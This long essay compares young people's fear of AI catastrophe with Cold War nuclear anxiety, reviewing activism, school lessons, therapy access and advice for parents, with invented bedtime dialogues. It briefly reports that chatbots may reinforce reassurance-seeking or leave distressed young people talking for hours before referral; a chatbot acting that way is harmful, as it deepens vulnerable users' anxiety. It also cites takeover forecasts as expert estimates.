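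The kind of action may matter too. A large American study, described by the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), followed adolescents into adulthood. Volunteering and voting were associated with better mental health later, while activism was associated with riskier health behaviour, possibly because young activists became frustrated when change was slow.

Collective action therefore looks more promising than solitary effort, but the evidence comes mostly from people who chose to take part, and many of them were adults. Hopeful messages alone may do little to reduce anxiety. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a randomised trial in which a positive "selfie" video did not reduce climate anxiety, although the researchers had expected it to.

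### The freeze, the treaties and the missiles

The freeze campaign made a simple demand, that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but President Reagan opposed a freeze and the superpowers never adopted one.

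Millions of people became activists for the first time that year, and the Bulletin credited this to the believable hope the campaign offered. Three years later, many had stopped expecting a freeze. Some turned to other approaches, and others gave up campaigning.

Teenagers who marched in 1982 waited five years for the treaty that scrapped the missiles in Europe. The United States and the Soviet Union then destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from each side checking the other's work. The world's stock of nuclear warheads also fell from its peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Historians still argue over how much credit belongs to the protesters and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, but young people could at least see from numbers they understood that the danger was falling.

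Children also took part. In 1982 Samantha Smith, a 10-year-old from Maine, wrote to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov to ask whether he was going to have a war. He wrote back and invited her to the Soviet Union, which she visited in July 1983. Critics said the Soviet government was using her for propaganda. Her story can support both views of children's activism, since she got an answer from one of the few people who could start a nuclear war, but he had his own reasons for answering.

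### Routes to influence over AI

A handful of companies decide what AI to build, within whatever limits governments set. In one respect, this should make the danger easier to stop than climate change. Russell Behr, a 17-year-old from Brooklyn interviewed in *Climate anxiety is widespread among youth* (Schiffman, 2022), pointed out that in the Cold War "people had to act to make things worse", whereas the climate gets worse through inaction. Dangerous AI also gets built only if someone acts. But companies build more capable AI every day, and customers pay for it, whereas no government launched a nuclear attack during the Cold War.

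The clearest results of youth campaigning on AI are in state law. Sneha Revanur founded the campaign group Encode in 2020, when she was 15. In 2024 it co-sponsored a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. It then co-sponsored a milder bill, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't stop a company from building anything. Adult legislators and other organisations also worked on the bill, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to Encode.

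Young campaigners have achieved less at the national level. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for years, after opposition from many groups, including Encode. The vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI but created no national rules. Members of Congress have introduced bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

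Lawsuits can put pressure on companies directly, though a child generally needs an adult to bring one. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over how ChatGPT had responded to him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. A court would probably find it much harder to deal with a harm that hasn't happened, such as extinction.

Protests over the risk of human extinction from AI have been small, and adults have led the best-known ones. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. They ended their strikes without the companies meeting their demands, and hunger strikes are not an example adults should hold up to teenagers. No AI protest seems to have matched the scale of the 2019 climate protests, which drew millions of young people worldwide.

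A career in AI safety offers a purpose, but it takes years to begin. Someone who is 14 in late 2026 would finish a first degree in about 2034, after several of the best-known dates in the warnings have passed. She can refuse to use AI today, which may spare her the guilt of using a product she fears. But this is a small individual act, like recycling, and one teenager's refusal will make no difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users. A pact among friends might be better for her, mainly because she would have their support.

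No published study seems to have measured whether young people who campaign on AI become less distressed. The climate research suggests they might become more distressed at first, since campaigning means reading and talking about the threat.

### Whether adults should urge children to act

Youth Today's *The opportunities and effects of climate action on adolescents* (2025) argues that climate action can meet needs adolescents already have, because at this age they become more willing to contribute to others and more sensitive to social rewards. In an Australian survey, *Hope, Coping and Eco-Anxiety*, young people said they felt more optimistic and a little more in control when taking climate action. *Exploring the relationships between worry about climate change* (2024) found that those who felt personally responsible for reducing climate change reported better wellbeing on average. This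 suggests that responsibility is not always a burden to children, although confident young people may simply be more willing to accept it.

The opposing argument is that adults are handing children a task that adults have failed at. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* warns that problem-focused coping can exaggerate personal responsibility and lead to guilt or burnout. Behr said it bothered him to hear from teachers that his generation would have to fix the climate, because it would be too late by the time his generation had any power. Thompson and colleagues want more young people to be able to take part, but they also write that young people "should not carry the burden".

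A child who has been told that her efforts matter may blame herself if the campaign fails. The nuclear freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze, and a 12-year-old who wrote letters for it in 1982 could have concluded by 1985 that she had not written enough. Adults who recruit frightened children can also be accused, as the nuclear psychologists were, of using children's fear for political ends. The accusation would be fair if a teacher presented one AI policy, such as a ban, as the cure for a pupil's anxiety.

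The two sides are partly talking about different children. Most of the encouraging evidence comes from young people who wanted to take part in activism, while the objections are strongest for frightened children who take part because an adult suggested it. The studies don't justify prescribing activism as a treatment for distress, but they also give no good reason to stop a 16-year-old who wants to go to a meeting with her friends, as long as the adults around her notice if she starts sleeping badly.

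The Bulletin advised organisers to offer newcomers first steps that were easy, public and likely to feel effective. It added that even a success would not build hope if it was too small compared with the nuclear threat. A child would find it difficult to achieve a large enough success on AI. An American who is 14 in late 2026 will be too young to vote in a federal general election until 2030, but her parents can vote in 2028.

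## Clinical reports and evaluations of school programmes

Most frightened children never joined a campaign and had to rely on whatever help their parents and schools offered. American schools ran air-raid drills in the 1950s and taught units on nuclear war in the 1980s. In the autumn of 2026, therapists are seeing clients who are afraid of AI. Adults have argued for decades about how to help, but they have seldom measured whether the help reduces young people's fear.

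### Duck-and-cover drills

In a typical drill, the teacher called out without warning, and the pupils dropped under their desks and covered their heads and necks. In the early 1950s New York City's schools also gave children metal name tags like the ones soldiers wear. Officially the tags were for identifying lost children, but an observant ten-year-old could guess that they might also be used to identify bodies.

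The government's materials introduced the bomb gently and cheerfully. Bert the Turtle starred in a 1951 comic book as well as a cartoon. According to The Appendix, civil defence cartoons advised children in a park to put their heads under the picnic blanket, and compared radiation burns to sunburn. This tone suited the child-rearing advice of the time, though it looks condescending now. The historians Peter Stearns and Timothy Haggerty found that Victorian experts had told parents to let children face their fears, because it built character. Twentieth-century experts increasingly told parents to prevent fear.

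A drill might have reassured a child by giving her something to do, or frightened her by showing that her teacher expected an attack. Most of the evidence comes from adults' recollections decades later, and people with vivid memories are the most likely to write them down. A fair test would have compared pupils at similar schools with and without drills in the same month. Comparing different years would have been misleading because schools had most reason to hold drills when the news was already frightening.

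It is hard to imagine an equivalent drill for AI, because pupils would have nothing to practise.

### Lessons about nuclear war

By the early 1980s many teachers thought schools should discuss nuclear war openly. Beardslee gives the best argument for this, which is that young people often learned about the threat from the media or friends, without help from the adults who usually looked after them, and many were bewildered by it.

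Several groups offered lessons. Ground Zero organised a week of public events about nuclear war in April 1982. Education Week (1982) reported that the group had developed a curriculum for high schools and colleges, which the National Education Association endorsed. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, wanted to train scientists to speak at schools and churches. It was also seeking money for a conference that would include secondary-school teachers.

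The same month, Education Week (1982) described a course by James Antal, a school chaplain. In one lesson, he gave his students a line marked off in years and asked them to write their personal dreams on it, such as college, marriage or children. He then gave them a second line and asked them to predict the world's political events over the next 20 years. He said they put a nuclear war before the year 2000 with "extraordinary frequency".

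The exercise would have shown a student that she planned to marry in a year when she also expected to be dead or at war. It could help a teacher start a conversation, but it is poor evidence of what students normally expected, because they made their predictions during a course on the nuclear arms race. Antal offered the course only to seniors with some background in international relations or ethics, and the exercise might have been cruel to 12-year-olds.

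The most disputed unit was *Choices* (1983), from the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the National Education Association. It had ten lessons for junior high school pupils, who are roughly 12 to 14. *Choices* covered the history of the arms race, the effects of nuclear weapons, and new ways for nations to settle conflicts. It also asked pupils to examine their behaviour in their own quarrels and to practise negotiating. Pupils can get better at handling quarrels even though they have no influence over Soviet missiles, and the unit's designers evidently hoped that this would help them understand conflicts between nations.

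ABC also supplied classroom material, sending half a million copies of a viewers' guide to schools and community groups before *The Day After*. One exercise asked readers to complete the sentence "My greatest fear about the Nuclear Age is". The Appendix points out that the guide was written on the assumption that readers were afraid, and a pupil who was not would have had to think of a fear to write down. Another question, however, asked whether Americans worry too much about things that may never happen.

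### Doctors who were also campaigners

Physicians for Social Responsibility told the public that hospitals could not cope after a nuclear attack, so the only effective medical response was to prevent one. American and Soviet cardiologists helped to found an international federation of doctors that spread the same message and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

Kenneth Porter, a psychiatrist who co-chaired the New York chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility, told the *New York Times* that people should talk about *The Day After* themselves. If they let television do the talking and feeling for them, he warned, they would "lock feelings of despair and fatalism inside them". The warning drew on the theory of psychic numbing. Talking about a frightening film is sensible, but the calm that followed the broadcast gave little support to Porter's prediction of psychological harm.

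The doctors' double role made their advice easy to attack. A paediatrician who campaigns against the bomb and says that fear of it is harming children may be right about both, but parents who support the government's policy have a reason to distrust what the paediatrician says about their child. The same problem would arise if a therapist treated young people's distress over AI catastrophe while campaigning for a ban on advanced AI.

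### The dispute over the lessons

Conservatives attacked the new units as propaganda. In July 1983 President Reagan told the American Federation of Teachers that some curriculum guides seemed aimed at frightening and brainwashing children.

The critics' best argument was about privacy. *How pacifist propaganda is put over on pupils*, an essay on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, describes an exercise in which pupils wrote letters to the newspaper advice column "Dear Abby" about the five things that worried them most in the world, and gave them to the teacher. Some textbooks told the teacher to hand the letters round for classmates to answer and to read the letters and answers aloud. The essay called this probing into pupils' private thoughts. This objection does not depend on Schlafly's politics, since a boy might write about his father's drinking and then hear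 a classmate's reply to it.

Like the open question in Toronto, the exercise left pupils free to name any worry, a merit the essay does not mention. A teacher could have kept that advantage and avoided the harm by not reading the letters aloud.

The pupils' age was also disputed. *Scaring children about nuclear war*, also on Schlafly's website, objects to a guide from Educators for Social Responsibility whose reading list began in kindergarten and included a book about Sadako Sasaki, the girl from Hiroshima who died of leukaemia. The essay exaggerates when it says that schools taught no other subject for as many years, not even reading or mathematics. But it is reasonable to ask whether a five-year-old needs a story about a child dying from a bomb.

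In ABC's discussion after *The Day After*, a teacher asked how to talk to students who he feared had become hopelessly cynical. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense during the Cuban missile crisis, answered with some irritation that adults should show confidence. The Appendix interprets this as blaming nervous parents and teachers for children's fears. McNamara's advice could have helped a child whose main evidence of danger was a frightened adult, but it would have done less for a 16-year-old who had read about the missiles herself.

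### What the lessons did to pupils

Adelson and Finn feared that teaching children about the bomb would make them more afraid, while many teachers hoped it would make them less afraid. In *Nuclear war anxiety and education*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, Albert (1989) tested this by comparing junior high school students who had taken a class on nuclear war with students who had not. Albert measured the students' optimism, active hope, pessimism, powerlessness and repression (pushing thoughts of the threat out of mind).

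In general the two groups did not differ. The students who had taken the class showed slightly less repression, but Albert called this only a trend, so it may have been chance. If the result is right, both sides expected too much from a few weeks of lessons. But a student thesis is weak evidence about schools in general. The result would also look the same if worried students were more likely to take the class and it calmed them to the level of everyone else.

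Lower repression is also hard to interpret. A psychiatrist who believed in psychic numbing would have called it progress, while a parent might have noticed only that a child who used to ignore nuclear war now brought it up.

Knowledge is easier to measure than hope, though more knowledge is not always an improvement. The students Richard Zweigenhaft studied in 1984 knew more about nuclear weapons than those he studied in 1982, but there was some evidence that they knew less about the political background. He thought this made them open to emotional appeals and to "dreamy concepts" such as Reagan's proposed missile shield. The example reflects his own politics, and he was studying students in general, not the effects of a course. Still, a unit that spends nine lessons on blast and radiation and one on treaties could plausibly have the effect he describes.

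A randomised trial, which assigns pupils or classes to different lessons by chance, is a much better test because it deals with the problem of who chooses the class. In spring 2025 the Boston public broadcaster GBH ran one on its own classroom materials about nuclear weapons, with nine teachers and 340 students. The evaluators first found out what the students already knew. With only nine teachers, one unusually good teacher could shift the result for a whole class, but the trial shows that such a school study is practical. A similar trial of lessons about AI could ask pupils about their worry and sleep beforehand and again a month later.

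### What therapists and parents say about AI

On 1 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that AI had become a regular subject in Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson's sessions. In Coleman's summary of the article for The Week, Thompson says that nobody is immune, "even my clients who are not working in tech". Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, describes the feeling as "vertigo" over whether a new advance will "increase opportunities or threaten human thriving".

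Reports like these can show that a problem exists and what it looks like. Thompson's account is good evidence that some people are troubled enough by AI to pay to talk about it. It also suggests that the worry has spread beyond people who build AI, though clients who live near the AI companies may hear more about AI than most Americans do.

Clinical reports cannot show how common the problem is. If a therapist sees 25 clients a week and five of them mention AI, the subject will come up on most working days, but those five reveal almost nothing about the wider population. People in therapy are more anxious than average, and a journalist writing about AI anxiety looks for therapists who have seen it. The reports also cannot show what caused the distress. A client who started sleeping badly in September may blame Jacob Coxon's post when a divorce that began the same month contributed more.

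A count across many clinics would be more useful than any single therapist's impression. Thomas Boll's survey of health facilities after *The Day After* was a rough attempt at such a count. Someone could repeat it for September 2026 if clinics recorded the reason for each visit in enough detail.

Commercial surveys are a poor substitute for clinical reports and programme evaluations. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, a figure from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. Its therapists suggest keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and concentrating on human experiences. Thriveworks gains customers if people decide that their worry needs treatment. "Anxious about AI" could also mean anything from brief stress at work to dread of extinction.

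Most of the published accounts from families come from parents. Molly Kinder, the mother in Shammas's report for CNN, had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye and was a block from the door when she stopped walking. She had worked at the Brookings Institution and then started an organisation on AI's effects on jobs, so she knew more about AI than most parents, but her knowledge didn't help that morning. She cleared her schedule. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother", she said.

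Kinder's story shows one way the fear could reach children too young for social media, since even a four-year-old may well notice that a parent is upset. To find out whether Kinder's children noticed anything, a reporter would have to ask them.

### Advice that leaves extinction out

Parents in 2026 can find plenty of guidance on AI, but much of it is about dangers other than catastrophe. In ParentMap, a psychologist says that parents should fear AI and mentions the existential risks that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, have warned about. The article then sets doomsday scenarios aside and discusses what children do with chatbots in their bedrooms. This focus is defensible, since far more children use chatbots than lose sleep over extinction, but it gives no guidance to parents whose children are that worried.

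*Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026), a newspaper column, opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race". The stated purpose of the conversations is to make children "feel at ease with the technology", which is an odd purpose to set in advance if a child's question is whether the technology will kill her. Bert the Turtle's creators had a similar aim, and the cartoon has aged badly because it was more reassuring than the facts justified.

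Some guidance for professionals has the same gap. In May 2026 BACP, a British association for counsellors and psychotherapists, published a long article in its journal about what young clients bring to therapy. The article cites a survey in which 59 per cent of people aged 16 to 25 worried about AI's effect on their job security. It also cites a mental health charity's list of pressures on young people, which includes wars and the climate. It does not mention extinction from AI, but it appeared four months before Coxon resigned, when fewer clients would have raised the subject.

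### A framework from Toledo

Edgington and Nelson (2026), of the University of Toledo's medical college, write about adolescents and AI in their clinical paper *AI and Existential Dread*. The dread they describe is the feeling of being replaceable, not the fear of AI catastrophe that the title suggests. A teenager sees AI write a better essay or song than she can, and wonders why she should bother to learn.

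Edgington and Nelson explain this with the theories of Erik Erikson and Irvin Yalom. Erikson, a psychologist, saw adolescence as the time when people work out who they are, and a machine that outdoes a teenager's best efforts could disturb that. Yalom, a psychiatrist, held that everyone has to come to terms with meaninglessness, isolation and death, and Edgington and Nelson suggest that stories of AI dominance may force these concerns on adolescents early. Of these ideas, only Yalom's concern with death could lead to a discussion of extinction, and they do not make that connection.

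The paper has no new data. It says clinicians are "beginning to hear" young people voice fears of being unnecessary, but gives no case, number or reference for this. Its claims about how teenagers react to AI's work rest mainly on one 2023 article. The paper is therefore a set of ideas for clinicians to try.

Some of the ideas would transfer to AI doom distress better than others. Edgington and Nelson advise clinicians to ask open questions about AI, because standard intake forms may miss fears of this kind. That seems right for fear of extinction too, since a clinician who asks only about sleep and appetite could treat a girl for weeks without learning that fear of AI is keeping her awake. They also recommend acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to accept a painful thought without fighting it and to act on what matters to them anyway. A therapist can begin this treatment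 without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

Their advice to teach adolescents about AI's limitations and its lack of consciousness would work less well. It might comfort someone who feels outdone by a machine, at least until a newer model no longer has those limitations. It would not relieve a fear of extinction, since an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

### Getting help in 1983 and in 2026

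A frightened teenager in 2026 has some advantages over one in 1983. There are more therapists, and people are less ashamed to see one. The BACP article describes young clients as familiar with the vocabulary of mental health and far more willing to talk about it than earlier generations.

Treatments have also improved. Philip Kendall published the first randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for children with anxiety disorders in 1994, so a clinician in 1983 had no talking therapy with comparable evidence. This therapy helps people test frightening beliefs and gradually face what they avoid. For example, a child who thinks every dog will bite can meet several gentle dogs. A therapist can't arrange a similar test of the belief that AI might kill people, and some leading researchers share that belief. But the therapy can still help young people spend less time checking the news and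 question their certainty that the worst will happen.

Getting an appointment is the harder part. In England, the share of 17- to 19-year-olds with a probable mental disorder more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, according to King's Fund figures in the BACP article, and services did not keep up. The Children's Commissioner for England reported that 270,300 of the 949,200 children with an active referral to mental health services in 2022–23 were still waiting for support. In the United States, Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026) cites clinician shortages, insurance problems and cost as barriers to care.

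A teenager distressed about AI catastrophe would probably wait longer than most if services put the most urgent cases first, because she may still be going to school and seeing her friends. Her therapist is also unlikely to have had any training on this fear. Most therapists in 1983 had no training on the fear of nuclear war either, but a school counsellor then could at least order a teaching unit such as *Choices*.

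### Taking the worry to a chatbot

Some young people now take their worries about AI to an AI system, whereas children who feared nuclear war could not talk to the technology that frightened them.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published figures from ten countries in June 2026. Global Issues' *Children are turning to AI for homework* (2026) reports UNICEF's estimate that at least 20 million children had used AI and that about two million of them, one in ten, asked it for advice about their worries. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the past six months. Of those users, 9 per cent did so for company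 or for someone to talk to, or about 7 per cent of all the children online.

The two surveys asked different questions, though their results were similar. A girl who asks a chatbot whether her mole is dangerous is seeking advice but would not call it company. Columbia Magazine gives a higher figure, nearly 20 per cent, for American adolescents who seek personal guidance from chatbots, but that category is broader and the children are older. None of the three figures measures how many children had asked about extinction.

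*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) illustrates the appeal of chatbots with a teenage girl lying awake at two in the morning over trouble with a friend. Her parents are asleep and a therapist's office is closed, but a chatbot will answer at once. Alex, a 21-year-old student and activist for the charity YoungMinds, told BACP that poor access to therapy is to blame and that relying on AI instead carries "way too much risk".

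Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports an American Psychological Association survey in which as many as 77 per cent of psychologists said their patients used AI, some for fun and many to support their mental health care. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told the university's magazine that people should not rely on chatbots for emotional support at all. His advice may be good for an adult who can afford a therapist but is less useful to a 15-year-old on a waiting list.

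The most worrying report, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026), describes an Irish text-message service to which chatbots were sending more young people, who arrived in greater distress. The service said it "takes longer to de-escalate them", and that it contacts the emergency services when de-escalation fails.

The chatbots may have made these young people more distressed, or kept them talking for hours when they needed help from a person. But chatbots may also suggest a helpline only once a conversation has become serious, so the people they refer would be more distressed than average even if the chatbots had done them no harm. Some might never have contacted a helpline otherwise. The service could learn more by asking people how long they had talked to the chatbot before making contact. The report covers all kinds of distress, so it is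 not evidence about fear of AI in particular.

### When the question is about AI itself

A child who asks a chatbot whether AI will kill everyone is asking a product of the industry she fears. She may suspect that the company wrote a reassuring answer to protect its business, while an alarming answer may frighten her more than a newspaper would because it seems to come from the AI itself.

An accurate list of experts' estimates of the probability of extinction might suit an adult writing an essay but could keep a 12-year-old awake. Flatly telling her that extinction is science fiction would be more reassuring, but it would misrepresent what experts believe. A parent can see a child's face and stop mid-sentence, whereas a chatbot has only her typed messages to go on, which may not reveal her age.

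Anxious people often ask for reassurance, feel better for a while and then need to ask again, and clinicians try not to reinforce this habit. Another danger of chatbots is that they will usually keep answering, whereas a tired parent eventually ends the conversation for the night. Joshua Fletcher, an anxiety therapist interviewed by BACP, thinks one of a therapist's greatest strengths is the ability to "sit in the uncertainty" with a client. This is hard for a chatbot because its users expect an instant reply.

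Surveys of how many children confide in chatbots cannot show whether the answers help. Children of the Digital Age describes one review of young people's chatbot conversations in which the researchers could read what the young people had typed but not the replies, which matter most for this question. Researchers could write a dozen messages in the words of a frightened 13-year-old, send them to the main chatbots several times each, and ask child psychologists to rate the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Some of the conversations should run to 30 or 40 messages, because a chatbot may give a careful first answer but then keep reassuring the child all night. No child would have to take part, though the researchers would need to repeat the test whenever the companies changed their models.

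## Advice for parents, teachers and clinicians

Nobody has tested a way of talking to children about AI catastrophe or published a trial of treatment for distress about it, so advice has to draw on other sources. Some advice, including the main treatment for anxious children, has been tested for other problems in trials that compared people who received it with people who did not. Some is inferred from the nuclear or climate studies, most of which could not separate cause from effect. Much of it, including most advice to parents, is professional opinion, which may be sensible but has not been tested.

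### Guidance to parents in the 1980s and now

In 1983, much of the advice to parents was about one broadcast, *The Day After*. Teachers' organisations told parents not to let children watch it alone, and a memo in New York City's schools warned that adults could not promise children that the threat wasn't real.

Current guidance covers any frightening news and starts from what the child already knows. In *How to Talk With Kids About Tragedies & Other Traumatic News Events*, written for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Schonfeld tells parents to ask children of every age what they have heard and what questions they have. He suggests that parents record the news, preview it, and then pause it to talk. He also warns against being too vague, because a child who hears only that some people got hurt in a faraway town may not understand why everyone is talking about it.

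CHC's *How to Talk to Children About Difficult News*, a Californian clinic's reprint of American Psychological Association guidance, advises parents to raise the subject first, because a child may misunderstand an adult's silence or overestimate what is wrong. It also suggests rehearsing the conversation and being willing to say "I don't know". Both pieces of guidance are professional opinion and cite no studies. Like the 1983 advisories, they hold that a child should not face frightening news alone, which fits Cantor's finding that frightened children mostly want attention from a caregiver.

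The current guidance was written for shootings, bombings and natural disasters, which have already happened by the time a parent explains them. Schonfeld suggests telling children that "the police and the government are doing their jobs" to keep what happened from happening again. A parent can usually say that honestly after a bombing in another city, but it doesn't fit a warning about an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and which governments may or may not prevent. The 1983 New York memo is a better guide because nuclear war was also a future threat.

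Guidance written about AI in 2026 is uneven. Bernard and McNall offer probably the best opening question, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" They also warn that a child who is told "Don't worry" learns to take the worry elsewhere. This is plausible, but they give no evidence for it, and McNall founded a company that provides programmes of this kind to schools. Their sample answer, which includes the claim that the experts are "slowing down and adding more safety checks right now", is much weaker. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

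### Mistakes of the nuclear period

Adults made four mistakes over nuclear fear that they could easily repeat with AI.

- **Silence.** Half of the Californian pupils surveyed in 1983 had never talked to their parents about nuclear war, and many Swedish teenagers took adults' silence for indifference.
- **False reassurance.** Civil defence cartoons compared radiation burns to sunburn. A child who later learned the truth had a reason to doubt the next thing an adult said about danger.
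- **Using children's fear as a political argument.** Once frightened children had testified to Congress, people argued about who had frightened them. Adults who want to ban AI, or to build it faster, should make their case without children's nightmares.
- **Assuming that all children are afraid, or that none are.** ABC's viewers' guide asked every reader to complete a sentence about their greatest nuclear fear. Some psychiatrists treated calm children as secretly terrified. But the quiet hotlines after *The Day After* did not mean that every child was fine.

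### What parents can do

A frightened parent should talk to another adult before talking to the child (professional opinion). Molly Kinder told Shammas that since becoming a mother her "number one task" had been to nurture her children and keep them alive. A parent who feels this way may start a conversation with her child mainly to relieve her own fear. An hour on the phone to a friend first may be enough. She doesn't have to pretend to be calm. According to the psychological association's guidance, children can learn from seeing an upset parent pull herself together and carry on.

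Parents should ask before explaining (professional opinion). Sarah Ruiz, a psychologist at the Californian children's hospital CHOC, suggests asking "What are people saying about it at school?" and recommends using the child's own words. A boy who is "scared of AI" might be afraid that his father will lose his job, or that a classmate will make a fake picture of him, and a talk about superintelligence would only give him another worry.

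It is best to answer the question the child asked and then stop, since she can ask if she wants to know more (professional opinion). Parents should also admit what they don't know (professional opinion). If an older child has seen a percentage for the risk of AI catastrophe, it helps to know that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. The same article noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the AI systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control. A parent can mention this, but should give the date, because companies have since released much stronger systems.

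Judging from the nuclear studies, it is reasonable to limit repeated exposure for children of any age. For a seven-year-old, this means turning off the news when she is in the room. A 15-year-old can mute certain words on social media and leave her phone outside the bedroom at night, and she is more likely to do so if she sets the limits herself. The 1983 household survey suggests that she will still pick up some of the gloom from other people, so she also needs chances to talk about it.

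Families should keep their routines and plans (professional opinion). If parents cancel a child's piano lessons because they think nothing matters any more, the child will conclude that they believe the catastrophe will come by the predicted date. Booking a holiday for next summer shows the child that they expect to be alive then.

Parents can offer reasons for hope as long as they also acknowledge the danger (inferred from climate studies). In Ojala's study, 12-year-olds who looked for solutions were less likely to feel bad if they also found reasons for trust and hope. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, worry that people are becoming so absorbed in what might go wrong that they overlook "what is beginning to go right". They have a point, but if a child asks whether AI will kill her, telling her about a new medicine doesn't answer her question.

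The best-supported advice for parents, which has been tested for anxiety disorders, is to give a good answer once or twice and then stop repeating it. In 2020 Eli Lebowitz and colleagues at Yale reported a trial with 124 anxious children aged 7 to 14. In one group only the parents attended sessions, where they learned to show sympathy and confidence while cutting back on things they did to help the child avoid anxiety, such as repeated reassurance. Their children improved about as much as children who had cognitive behavioural therapy themselves. The sessions taught several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much the change in reassurance contributed.

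Ruiz points out that younger children may need to hear an explanation several times before they understand it. A seven-year-old who asks again two days later is probably still working out what a parent said. But a 12-year-old who asks for the fifth time in one night whether she is safe has understood the answer and is asking again to relieve her fear.

Chatbots can reinforce the same habit. In a New York Times column, clinicians describe chatbot conversations that settle into "patterns of reassurance-seeking and rumination" that people find hard to notice in themselves. A parent whose child has been asking a chatbot about extinction could read the answers with the child and agree on a time to stop (professional opinion).

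### A seven-year-old at bedtime

The three exchanges that follow are invented, and nobody has tested the wording on children. Each applies the advice above to a different age.

A seven-year-old girl hears from a boy that robots are going to kill everybody, and she asks her father whether it's true. He says, "Don't be silly, that's only in films." She stops asking, which he may take for success, but she has learned that her question was silly and still doesn't know what to make of what the boy told her. A long explanation of how a computer might come to have its own goals would be no better, because it would give her several new things to fear.

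A father whose young daughter is worried about AI could ask her, "What did you hear?" If she says that Ben told her the robots come at night, he can say, "No robot is coming to our house tonight. Some people are making very clever computers, and other people are working hard to make sure they're safe. That's a job for grown-ups. If you feel worried, you can always tell me." Then he can read her the usual story.

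The better answer works because he found out what she was afraid of. She feared a robot in the house that night, and he could honestly rule that out. He made no promise about the next 20 years, which she hadn't asked about. If she had asked whether everyone would die, he could have said that he didn't think so and that looking after her was his job.

Current guidance differs on whether to raise such subjects with preschool children. HIPRC's *How to Talk to your Child*, a leaflet from an injury research centre in Seattle, advises parents not to bring up a tragedy with a preschooler unless the child does. Schonfeld thinks even preschoolers will hear about a major crisis and should hear about it from a parent. The leaflet's advice suits AI better, because a four-year-old may well not hear that AI could cause extinction, whereas she will hear about a shooting at a nearby school.

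### A twelve-year-old who has seen a video

A 12-year-old boy comes downstairs at ten o'clock and says, "There's a video that says we'll all be dead by 2030. The people who make AI said so." His mother, who has read the news, tries to be accurate and tells him they only think there's a ten per cent chance.

Her answer may lead the boy to attach Evan Hubinger's ten per cent figure to the wrong date, because the figure was for a decade. The answer is also unlikely to comfort him, since a 12-year-old can work out that ten per cent of a class of 30 is three children.

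She would do better to ask which part is bothering him. He says he's bothered that the people in charge agreed with the video. "Some of them did," she says, "and it's all right to find that scary. Other people who know a lot about AI think it won't happen. Nobody knows for certain, and the date is a guess. I expect you'll grow up, and I'm planning for it. Lots of people are trying to make AI safer, and some are trying to get laws passed." Then she asks whether he wants to mute videos like that for a while, and reminds him that he has swimming in the morning.

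The parent has admitted the worst fact, which the child already knew, so he has no reason to think she is hiding something. A parent who doesn't believe "I expect you to grow up" should leave it out and say only that she is planning for him to grow up, which she can make true by doing so.

A child may come back late at night to ask whether a parent is sure of an earlier answer. The parent shouldn't claim a certainty she never had. She could say, "You've asked me that, and I gave you my best answer. I think you're asking again because you're worried. I'll sit with you for five minutes, and then we're both going to bed." If this happens most nights for a couple of weeks, the child needs more help than a parent can give at bedtime.

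### A seventeen-year-old and university

A 17-year-old girl is filling in university applications and says she doesn't see why she should bother. Her father says, "People said the same about the bomb, and we're all still here. You're going."

Forty years without a nuclear war is poor evidence about AI, and a bright 17-year-old may well say so to an adult who offers it as reassurance. The adult has also missed the chance to find out what she fears. She might expect to die before she graduates, or she might expect AI to do every job a degree would qualify her for.

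If he asks, and she says she means both, he can discuss them one at a time. On extinction, he could say, "I can't promise you it won't happen. But suppose you don't go to university, and in 2031 everyone is still here. What would you wish you had done?" She would lose a great deal by giving up on university if the warnings are wrong, and gain rather little if they are right.

The strength of that argument depends on whose forecast she believes. Hubinger's estimate, taken as 10 per cent spread evenly over the decade, implies about a 5 per cent chance of extinction before she finishes a four-year degree in 2031. It would be odd to turn down a university place over that. Paul Christiano's estimate of about even odds of a takeover within three years, if development continues at full speed, is much harder to answer. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably give more weight to enjoying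 the next three years.

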